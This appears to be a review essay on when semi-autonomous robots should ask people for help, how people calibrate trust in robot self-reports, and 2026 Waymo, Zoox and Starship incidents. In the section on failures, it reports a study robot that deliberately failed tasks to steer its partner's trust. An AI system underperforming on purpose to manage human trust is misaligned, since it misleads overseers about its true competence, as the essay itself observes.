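When the expert took over at random for half of all decisions, success rose by less than 3 points. R2-VLA gained about 9 points from the same amount of help, so its estimates do identify the moments when help matters. But on the longest tasks, the expert made 66.3% of the decisions and the robot still succeeded only 42.7% of the time. The expert was another trained policy that could respond at once to every request. A person could not do this, and would have little reason to use a robot that needed so much help. *INSIGHT* (2025), which also uses a policy's uncertainty to trigger requests, found that signals tracked over time were more useful for this than a conformal threshold.

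Liu and colleagues add the expert's corrections to the robot's store of demonstrations. Over several rounds, the robot succeeded more often and asked for help less often. Each addition changes how the robot behaves, so they have to set the threshold again with new tasks. This is easy in a simulator, but a real robot would need 4,000 runs per round to test 20 candidate thresholds on 200 tasks each.

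A limit on the overall failure rate is also a limit on an average, so it can hide a high failure rate in one environment. The delivery robot fails on 9.6% of its trips when it never asks for help, so a company that set a limit of 10% and then minimised requests would choose a robot that enters every building site without asking for help.

### When no help comes in time

These methods generally assume that someone will answer the robot's requests. Basich and colleagues prove that a robot whose only option is to ask permission may never finish its task, because a person could refuse every request. They avoid this by including the option of full human control, which always completes the task. But people can handle only so many requests at once, and a delivery robot whose operator is busy with another robot can't hand over control, so it needs something safe to do while it waits.

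A robot that asks for help usually has to stop and wait. A planetary rover can wait for hours, and a robot on a wide pavement can wait for minutes with little harm beyond a late parcel, but a robot on a road or railway track cannot wait safely. Suppose a successful delivery is worth 1, a failed one is worth −9, and a handover is worth 0.5 if help comes in time, which has a 50% chance of happening. If waiting in vain does no harm, as on the pavement, stopping to ask is worth 0.25, and the robot should carry on only if its chance of success is above 92.5%. On the track, waiting in vain is as bad as a failed delivery, so stopping to ask is worth 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 9 = −4.25, and the robot should carry on if its chance of success is above 47.5%. A fixed rule of stopping whenever confidence falls below 95% would be dangerous on the track, because the robot would often stop when it would do better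 to carry on.

A robot can also slow down or retreat, but it can lose these options during a manoeuvre. In the overtaking task that Basich and colleagues simulated, a car behind a parked lorry can safely wait, or edge out slowly to see what is coming. Once it is in the oncoming lane, it can't safely stop, and it may be unable to reverse because the car behind has moved into the gap. Basich and colleagues therefore let the car ask for approval only before it pulls out. After that, a person is either driving or already watching and ready to take over.

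A delivery robot travelling at 1.5 metres a second crosses a 7-metre-wide road in under five seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to understand the scene cannot help with a problem that arises halfway across, so the robot has to resolve any uncertainty about the crossing before it leaves the kerb.

The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in a register of incidents, describes a driverless car that became stranded on the tracks at a level crossing on 17 November 2026. With the barriers down and the warning lights flashing, the car reversed through a barrier arm to get clear. It damaged the arm, but there was no report of a train hitting the car. A rule against driving through barriers is sensible almost everywhere, but here it would have kept the car in the path of a train. It would have been better for the car to wait before the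 crossing until there was room on the far side.

Fallbacks such as asking for help or waiting don't work if the robot doesn't detect that anything is wrong. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* describes an accident in Tallinn on 26 October 2026, in which a delivery robot crossed on a red light and a city bus braked sharply and hit it. According to the city's transport company, up to nine passengers were injured. Starship, which operates the robot, said the robot had misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up.

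The two companies also disagreed about what the robot did next. The transport company alleged that the robot left the scene before the police arrived, but Starship said its data showed that it had moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. Clearing the road may be the right fallback for traffic, but it can look like running away to the people who were hurt. While Starship investigated, it routed its robots away from the junction so that none had to judge that signal again.

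## How people use what a robot says about itself

Every rule for when a robot should ask a person for help depends on the person responding sensibly. But a dispatcher may ignore an accurate warning or act on a wrong one. In experiments, people change what they leave to a machine based on its reports, but often they do so even when the reports are wrong.

### Trust ratings and observed reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and reliance by recording which tasks people leave to the machine. A robot's report about itself helps only if it brings people's reliance closer to what the robot can do in each environment, so a higher trust rating is not always an improvement. The company gains if a dispatcher starts to trust the delivery robot more on pavements, where it is reliable, but more trust at building sites would lead to more parcels ending up in trenches.

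*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 papers whose experiments tried to match people's trust to a machine's capability, leaving out studies that only tried to raise trust. In most of the papers, experimenters compared the average trust ratings of a more reliable machine and a less reliable one, and treated trust as calibrated if the more reliable machine's rating was higher. People would pass this test if they gave 9 out of 10 to a robot that succeeds 98% of the time and 8 to one that succeeds 60% of the time, yet they might still send the second robot across every building site. Correlating trust with reliability is somewhat better, but people whose trust closely follows reliability may still overreact to each change.

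The most informative method compares what people did with what they should have done. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues described in the review, participants could search images for dangerous vehicles themselves or leave the job to an automated aid. The researchers knew the payoffs and the aid's reliability, so they could work out how many images a person ought to leave to it. Leaving 18 was too many and leaving 10 was too few. Only 18 of the 96 papers used such a measure. It can mislead as a measure of trust, because people may also delegate to save effort, but relying on a robot where it is unreliable leads to the same failures whatever the reason. None of the studies took place in the field.

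Overall trust also predicts what people will delegate less well than their estimates of a robot's capability and intentions do. Xie and colleagues compared statistical models of their players' decisions about the simulated drone, using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. The model that included players' estimates of the drone's capability and intentions scored 82 points better than the model based on overall trust alone, and a gap of 10 is usually decisive. Overall trust still improved the predictions, since removing the part of it that capability and intention did not explain made the full model's score 37 points worse.

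Some of their players also mistook a weak but cautious drone for a strong and cautious one. Asked at the end which of four types of drone they had worked with, 22.5% of those with a weak but cautious drone made this mistake. The figure was 52.5% among players who thought a human was flying it. This is probably because a cautious drone picks the easier site and so succeeds more often. Similarly, a delivery robot that correctly hands over control at every building site will have an excellent record, and someone who sees only that record may conclude that the robot could manage building sites too.

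### Reports that change what people delegate

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes the most direct test with a robot, though the robot was simulated. The 155 online participants had to get it across a grid about 30 squares long and 7 wide, most of which stayed dark until the robot came near. Driving into a crater ended the attempt, and debris threw the robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants could take over the driving or hand it back at any time. Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence in one of five grades from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants got grades based on the outcome assessment from Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, and others got grades chosen at random.

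Informed reports changed how much participants relied on the robot but had little effect on how much they trusted it. Participants failed less often with informed reports than with none. They did more of the driving themselves after the two lowest grades and left more to the robot after the others. Their ratings of the robot's reliability and capability rose slightly with informed reports, but neither rise was statistically significant. Both ratings were at least one standard deviation higher for a robot that drove well than for one that often moved at random.

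Participants tended to follow the random reports too. They had little chance to discover that these reports were worthless, because the tasks came in sets of four, too few to judge a five-grade scale well. The statistical tests treat more than 1,200 attempts as independent, although the same 155 people made about eight each, so the very small p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The payments make it harder to judge whether people relied on the robot the right amount. Participants began each task with 5 points. They lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for giving up, and 0.1 for each move they made themselves. Driving the length of the grid themselves would lose them about 3 points, so letting the robot drive gave a higher expected score whenever its chance of success was above about 40%. Someone who let the robot drive after a "bad" report may therefore have made the right choice.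 Conlon and colleagues measured the robot's share of the moves, which shows that reliance changed in the right direction but not whether it changed enough. Participants also gave up more often when the robot gave reports, which may explain some of the drop in failures.

Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, did count reliance errors, but their experiment involved no robot. Sixteen engineers and scientists worked with software that sorted photographs into ten classes, such as "cat" and "truck". They took part in two rounds of eight people. For each of 50 images, the software indicated whether it needed help, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to label the image instead. Everyone used two versions of the software, both correct on 80% of images. One version requested help based on the probability it gave its chosen label,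 and the other used a second network trained to predict whether the label was right. The table shows the averages from the first round.

| Result | Label probability | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Needless takeovers, out of about 40 correct labels | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Wrong labels let through, out of about 10 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Accuracy of person and software together | 90% | 95% |

Better self-assessment roughly halved both overreliance and underreliance. Reported trust was 34% higher in the first round and 52% higher in the second. The two versions were equally accurate, so the rise in trust would be hard to interpret on its own. The drop in both overreliance and underreliance shows that people were relying on the software more appropriately.

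The system adjusted its requests to the person's behaviour. In the first round, it raised its threshold for asking by five points whenever someone stepped in unasked, and lowered it by five whenever someone refused a request. In the second round, it used a prediction of the person's trust. Both versions of the software made these adjustments, so the experiment shows the benefit of better self-assessment, not of adapting to trust. The participants and researchers all worked at HRL Laboratories, and the researchers have applied for a patent on the technology. The participants could also see each photograph and recognise a truck as well as the software could, whereas a remote operator may not be able to tell from a video feed how deep a trench is.

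Real-time confidence reports had a similar effect on people steering a robot along a course. In *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco summarises an experiment in which 12 people worked without this feedback and 16 with it. The feedback made no difference to trust, but people who received it divided control between themselves and the robot better. They also had a higher workload and switched modes more often. The groups were small, and their average ages were 37 without feedback and 22 with it, so age could explain some of the difference. In a project summary on Grantome, however, the research team concludes that feedback can improve trust but gives the operator more work.

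### After the robot has failed

People's trust in a robot depends on what they have seen it do as well as on the confidence it reports, and the order in which they saw it matters. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013), the full account of the experiment Yanco summarises, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues measured trust while people were using the robot. They argue that a questionnaire at the end misses changes along the way and gives too much weight to the first and last events. Early drops in reliability affected trust differently from drops in the middle or near the end. Two dispatchers who see the same number of failures could therefore trust the robot differently if one started during a week of roadworks and saw more of the failures early.

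People also tend to adjust their trust too little or too much when a machine's reliability changes. In one study that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, users thought a machine whose reliability fell from 100% to 80% was less reliable than one that had been at 80% all along. When a machine improved, users' opinion of it rose by less than its reliability did. In an earlier experiment, *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found that participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance.

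*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on overreliance, in which a physical robot guided each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, it performed badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher steered it into the wrong room and made it circle twice. The corridor then filled with artificial smoke, a fire alarm sounded, and the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door the participants had come in through. All 26 followed it. If 13 of them had just seen it fail, the result implies with 95% confidence that at least 79% of similar people would follow a robot they had just seen fail.

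The robot pointed to a real exit, so following it was not obviously wrong. But in follow-up trials, some participants obeyed even when it directed them to a dark room blocked by furniture. Most of the volunteers were students, who may have assumed that a university would not put them in danger. Still, online studies such as those of Conlon and Xie may underestimate how far people will follow a robot in an emergency. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suggest that in the realistic emergency, the robot became an authority figure under time pressure.

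A robot can also regain trust without giving people information they can use. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people assembled puzzles with a physical robot that failed by design in three of the six puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to close its gripper. The average trust rating fell from 6.7 out of 7 to 5.7 after the first failure. The robot responded to each failure in one of three ways. It carried on without acknowledging the failure, said "Something might have gone wrong with me" and apologised, or named the error, apologised and corrected any misplaced piece.

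When the robot misplaced or dropped a piece, both kinds of admission led to much higher trust than silence. The full explanation and repair did not raise trust significantly more than the vague apology. A larger study might find a difference, but a company that judged its robots by trust ratings alone would have little reason to pay for accurate diagnosis. The researchers measured trust by questionnaire and did not test whether people then delegated the right tasks.

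*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) also found that, in construction-style tasks, expressive behaviour after an error won back some trust but did not make up for poor performance. People became less willing to give the robot work after as few as two errors. Giving it less work is sensible if the errors show that it can't do the job, but it is a mistake to withdraw the robot from pavements because of two errors at building sites.

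Some researchers have let robots manage trust through their choice of actions. The table-clearing robot in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) estimated how much its partner trusted it. It moved low-risk objects first to build trust, and sometimes failed on purpose to adjust it. This improved the team's performance in a study with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot. But deliberate failures make the robot's record a worse guide to its competence, because a dispatcher who can't tell them from real failures will learn the wrong success rate. The robot could avoid this problem by truthfully saying that it can't do the next task, if people acted on what it said.

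### Percentages, words and reasons

A percentage is the most precise form of report, but it is useful only to someone who knows what percentage the task requires. With the values used for the delivery robot, the dispatcher should send a courier unless the robot's chance of success is above 95%, so even 90% is too low. The five grades that Conlon and colleagues used already include the user's standard, since "good" means that the robot expects to exceed the user's minimum. If that minimum were a courier's trip, the delivery robot's outcome assessments of 0.44 on pavements and −0.85 at building sites would be reported as "good" and "very bad", and the dispatcher could decide from those grades alone.

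The disadvantage is that a word like "good" doesn't show the standard behind it. If the company switches to glassware and a failure costs 18 instead of 9, the pavement score falls to 0.14, which is "fair", but the robot will go on reporting "good" unless someone updates the calculation. Five grades may also be more than people use. The differences in control that Conlon and colleagues found were between the two lowest grades and the higher ones, as if participants treated the scale as two options, "drive it yourself" and "let it drive".

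Evidence on numerical reports is mixed. In the review by Wischnewski and colleagues, one study found that showing a machine's confidence helped people calibrate their trust, and another found that showing the probability of each possible answer did not. In a third, people trusted uncertainty cues too much when the cues were unreliable. In a fourth, people who received a false reliability figure soon ignored it and relied on what they saw. People may correct a bad report only where they see enough results, which would explain the difference between the last two findings. A dispatcher would then notice a wrong figure for pavements within weeks, but might never notice one for frozen building sites.

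A robot's explanations can persuade people to follow it without helping them judge whether it is right. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that when the crowd in a simulated emergency was going another way, people were more likely to follow a robot that explained its directions. This helps only if the robot is right. The studies of explanations that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed had conflicting results. In one, explanations helped only when the system was unreliable. Other researchers found that more detail about how a system worked made people worse at noticing its mistakes, perhaps because there was too much to take in.

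A robot's stated reason is most useful when the person can check it. A remote operator who reads "crossing signal hard to read because of glare" knows to look at the signal, while "low confidence" doesn't indicate what to check. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* similarly recommends that a robot gathering information show evidence, such as a photograph of the workspace, and let people verify the result.

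Statements about particular environments have the advantage that people can use them before the robot sets out. The evidence for them comes mostly from driving research. In a study by Khastgir and colleagues that the review describes, telling people what an automated vehicle could and couldn't do raised their trust in both a capable vehicle and a less capable one, and reduced accidents with the less capable one. The drop in accidents suggests that people used the less capable vehicle more safely even though they trusted it more, so a rise in trust ratings alone doesn't show overreliance. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) goes further and proposes structured first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before using it unsupervised. For example, a new dispatcher might watch the delivery robot try to cross a trench with an empty box.

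People may also do better with fewer reports. In another study from the review, Okamura and Yamada showed a cue only when someone seemed to be relying on a system too much or too little. Those participants outperformed others who saw the system's performance information all the time. Based on the steering experiment, Yanco similarly recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing. A dispatcher then has to assume that a silent robot is working, although it may be silent because it has missed the problem.

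### Alarms that people stop answering

An alarm reduces the robot's report to two levels, and its value depends on whether people act when it sounds, which is called compliance. False alarms reduce compliance. In one experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues cite, false alarms lowered a system's perceived trustworthiness more than missed events did. Another study found that one inaccurate system made people check similar but independent systems more often. A single robot with a faulty sensor could therefore make a dispatcher doubt the whole fleet.

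An alarm that is usually false can still be worth answering. In 100 pavement trips, the alarm described in the first section sounds about 11.6 times, and 9.8 of those alarms are false. If the dispatcher sends a courier every time, each false alarm lowers the trip's value by 0.5, the difference between a successful robot trip and a courier's trip, while each true alarm raises it by 9.5. The average value of a pavement trip rises from 0.80 to 0.92.

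Few dispatchers would keep answering an alarm that is false five times out of six. If a dispatcher answers alarms only as often as they turn out to be true, which psychologists call probability matching, the dispatcher responds to about 16% of the pavement alarms. Most of the benefit then disappears, and the average value of a trip is 0.82. Answering at the same 16% rate does much more harm at building sites, where 86% of alarms are true. Answering all of them raises the average value of a trip there from −3 to 0.39, but answering 16% raises it only to about −2.5.

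The company could raise the alarm threshold on pavements, which would reduce false alarms but miss more failures. It could also make the alarm name the environment, so that false alarms on open pavements do not make dispatchers distrust a warning such as "building site ahead". Or it could use an alarm that shows several levels of likelihood. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a study in which people took longer to adjust their trust with such alarms than with simple on-off warnings, so the extra information might not help a dispatcher who is new to the job.

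### A supervisor with little to do

A robot that seldom needs help is hard to supervise. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People also lose the skill to take over, because the machine does the work that used to keep them in practice. The cases they must take over are also the hard ones, because the machine handles the easy ones.

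As a robot becomes more reliable, its operator gets less practice at rescuing it. Suppose a delivery robot makes 20 trips a day and needs rescuing on one trip in 50. Its operator performs a rescue every two or three days. If the makers reduce this to one trip in 5,000, the operator performs a rescue about once in 250 working days, possibly on a street they have never seen. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. Her remedies include having operators take manual control for a short time in every shift and practise on simulators, though nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault.

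Long periods without a failure also raise trust for poor reasons. A robot that succeeds on 98% of pavement trips has a 36% chance of completing any 50 in a row without a failure, and an operator who has seen only those 50 may think it never fails. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* says the most important case is a person who has come to trust a robot too much after many routine handovers, and that single-session studies cannot observe this. Almost all the experiments described here lasted one session. The project summary on Grantome says operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of its situation, so inattentive supervisors may also be overconfident.

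### How many robots one person can supervise

Adding robots can keep a supervisor busy. In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can handle. A common version uses neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to get it going again, including time spent understanding the scene.

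fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If the delivery robot works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, the fan-out is 20/2 + 1 = 11. The operator can help ten other robots for 2 minutes each while the first one works alone.

This works only if the robots need help one at a time. If they need it at random moments, some will have to wait while the operator is busy. The table uses a standard queueing model in which both times vary randomly around the same averages of 20 and 2 minutes.

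| Robots per operator | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 0.9 minutes |
| 8 | 59% | 2.2 minutes |
| 11 | 79% | 4.3 minutes |

With the full eleven robots, nearly four requests in five have to wait, which is dangerous if a robot has stopped in the road. A busy operator may also rely on the robots more than their reliability justifies. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with a heavier workload relied more on an unmanned system.

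The queueing model still assumes that each robot gets into difficulty independently, which isn't true of robots that share an environment. If heavy rain blinds the cameras of all eleven at once, the last one waits 20 minutes for help. If the rain also cuts neglect time from 20 minutes to 4, the fan-out falls to 4/2 + 1 = 3, and the operator can't catch up until the weather clears. To keep to three robots per operator, the company would have to hire more operators for wet days or bring eight of the robots in before the rain starts.

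## What driverless fleets and remotely assisted robots show in use

Driverless taxis are the semi-autonomous robots with the most thorough public record. US companies that run them must report crashes and software recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Most of the record concerns Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its taxis have nobody at the wheel, but they can send questions to a remote worker. On city streets they crash far less often than human drivers. Yet in 2026 they drove into closed freeway lanes so many times that California banned them from its freeways.

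### Crashes on city streets

In its safety data, Waymo compares its injury crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the number human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
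| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's highest rate is about 1.7 times its lowest. Waymo's performance therefore varies less across these cities than that of human drivers.

Waymo counts every crash, regardless of fault. Its crash rates for human drivers come from police records and traffic counts in the same counties, and cover passenger vehicles on the same types of road. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's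 rate would still be 74% lower.

Waymo made this comparison itself, but it publishes the crash and mileage data so that others can repeat it. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, used the same methods and covered 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, it found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Those figures are now 93% and 86%, over nearly five times the distance.

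Waymo's driverless cars have crashes with serious or fatal injuries 95% less often than human drivers do. Waymo's percentages imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. A count of three makes the estimate uncertain, but even about nine crashes, the upper end of a 95% interval, would be a reduction of 85%. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

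The cars' advantage depends on the type of crash. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the published totals don't separate those in which the Waymo car hit another vehicle from those in which it was hit.

The human benchmark is an average across all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so the data don't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. None of the cities gets much snow. Waymo also lacks the mileage data needed to adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

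Two other limits matter more for what happened later in the year. The comparison leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. It also includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, to match how police record crashes. If a bus brakes hard to avoid a robotaxi and people on the bus fall, their injuries don't count. The comparison also excludes cases where a robotaxi drives past construction workers in a closed lane without hitting anyone.

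### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in the spring of 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. In each, a car drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone that the road authorities had planned in advance. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events. It recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles in June and returned to freeways on 25 June.

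In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closures. In the Bay Area, according to Waymo, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly put more weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car might have detected the cones and driven between them anyway. The recall report doesn't specify how many cars made each mistake or whether any requested help.

The two mistakes need different fixes. If a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, its confidence will probably be high, so a rule that makes it ask for help when confidence is low won't stop it. If it detects the closure but swerves in to avoid something else, better perception won't help, because the fault is in how it ranks dangers. Waymo tried to fix both mistakes in its update, and also made cars slow down when they detect that they may already be in a construction zone, which limits the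 harm if they recognize the zone late. Separately, Waymo changed its operations to identify planned closures better, much as a dispatcher with a map can keep a delivery robot away from known building sites.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the documents for a new recall list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo had updated its software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but the three cars in the 9 November incidents still entered lanes that workers had closed off with cones.

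Waymo's cars had 13 listed entries into closures in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. These counts are too small to show whether the June repair had any effect, especially as Waymo may have driven more freeway miles in one period than in the other. They also can't be used to calculate a success rate. Entering 13 closures in the spring would mean the cars handled 98.7% correctly if they met 1,000, and 99.987% if they met 100,000. Nobody outside the company can tell which figure is closer, because the June report doesn't give the number of closures the cars met.

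On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV cited two incidents, which Paoletto (2026) describes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. In one, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this incident to 5 November, which would put it among the first eight incidents in the recall documents, not the last three.

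The other incident happened during a traffic break, in which one or more highway patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody can pass while workers clear the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). A Waymo car on Highway 280 tried to pass anyway and, according to Rivers, briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. The video doesn't show what the car had recognised. The car may have treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake, or identified it as police and misunderstood what the officer wanted.

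Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the country. It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, but at the end of November it still had no permanent repair, so the cars were staying off freeways.

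Wilkins, linking to the recall report, quotes a description of the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This suggests that recognition was at least part of the problem in the autumn too, but it doesn't show whether any of the 11 cars recognised the closure and drove in anyway.

### Smoke, floods and hand signals

Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, had a clearer case of a vehicle failing to recognize a hazard. On 20 June 2026, one of its vehicles drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene where nobody had put out cones. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the recall report's statement that the software "may fail to detect heavy smoke". The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A Zoox employee gave it remote guidance, and it reversed out. The article doesn't make clear whether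 the vehicle requested this guidance or the employee noticed the problem first, but the help came after the vehicle had entered the smoke. Zoox recalled its whole fleet in July.

Waymo's cars made a different mistake in floods. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that on faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross would sometimes slow down without stopping. The car detected the possible danger but responded wrongly. Slowing down is sensible when a robot is unsure about a shadow on the road, because it gives the robot more time to check, but a car that only slows down can still drive into deep water.

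Driverless cars have had similar trouble with school buses. US drivers must stop for a bus that has extended its stop arm to let children on or off. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus on 22 September 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its arm. The car probably detected the bus, since it slowed, but it might have slowed for any large vehicle at the kerb, whether or not it recognised the signal to stop.

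The second of Waymo's November recalls concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The car had recognised the situation correctly, but it seems to have treated the instruction as over once it could no longer see the officer. A human driver who lost sight of the officer behind a passing lorry would assume the officer was still there. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

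### Asking a person and getting the wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and, as the earlier sections recommend, sent a question to remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the National Transportation Safety Board, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus during that stop, one of them just before the agent replied, which might have made the bus look as if it was no longer loading.

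*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, gives the fullest account of how this kind of help works. In February 2026 Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven companies employ people to help when a car can't proceed or its software has low confidence about how to. These people generally answer a question, approve a manoeuvre or suggest a route rather than steer or brake, and the car's software remains responsible for the driving. Tesla's staff can also drive the car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

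The companies told Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo said that its cars can reject a suggestion. Markey's office notes that the Austin case casts doubt on this, and the problem seems to go beyond a single mistake. A car requests help when its software can't resolve a question. The software can reject a suggestion to drive into a wall it has detected, but it has little basis for rejecting the answer "No" when it couldn't tell whether the bus's signals were active.

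It could still treat the answer as evidence and not as a command. Suppose the car puts the chance that the signals are active at 70%. Suppose also that agents answer "No" for 5% of buses with active signals and 95% of buses without them. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

0.7 × 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 11%

Given an 11% chance that the agent was wrong, the car should look again or ask someone else, because waiting a few more seconds at the kerb would do little harm and passing an active bus could kill a child. This calculation works only if the 70% is calibrated and the company knows how often its agents make mistakes, including when the video is poor.

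Markey's office asks whether the agent in the Austin case held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The agent was in Michigan. About half of Waymo's remote workforce is overseas, including some agents in the Philippines, according to Waymo, and those agents need a local licence but not an American one. A delay of a fraction of a second seems unlikely to have mattered, because the car had already stopped, but a connection much worse than usual might have.

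### Delays

The table shows the one-way delays in the companies' answers to Markey's office, in milliseconds. A dash means that the office gives no figure.

| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, agents overseas | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from car to person, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
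| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous to drive a car remotely. It found no research or federal standard on how much delay is acceptable for remote advice. The limit should be looser for advice, because the car can control itself while it waits. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 7 metres during a connection delay of 250 milliseconds. If the remote agent then needs five seconds to understand the scene, the car travels another 145 metres. In that case, most of the delay comes from the agent, and a faster connection would do little to shorten it.

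Remote assistance is mainly useful to a car that has stopped or can stop safely. It couldn't have prevented the collision in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but still hit a child, who had minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote agent helped afterwards by calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb.

### When many cars ask at once

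All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars need help. The office doesn't give the number of cars per remote agent either, and that ratio would mean little without the frequency. One agent could easily handle 100 cars if each asked a short question once a day, but not if each asked every ten minutes. The refusal also makes it hard to judge how much the cars' good record on city streets depends on people. Waymo says remote assistance has helped it expand safely, so its crash rates reflect the performance of the cars and the agents together.

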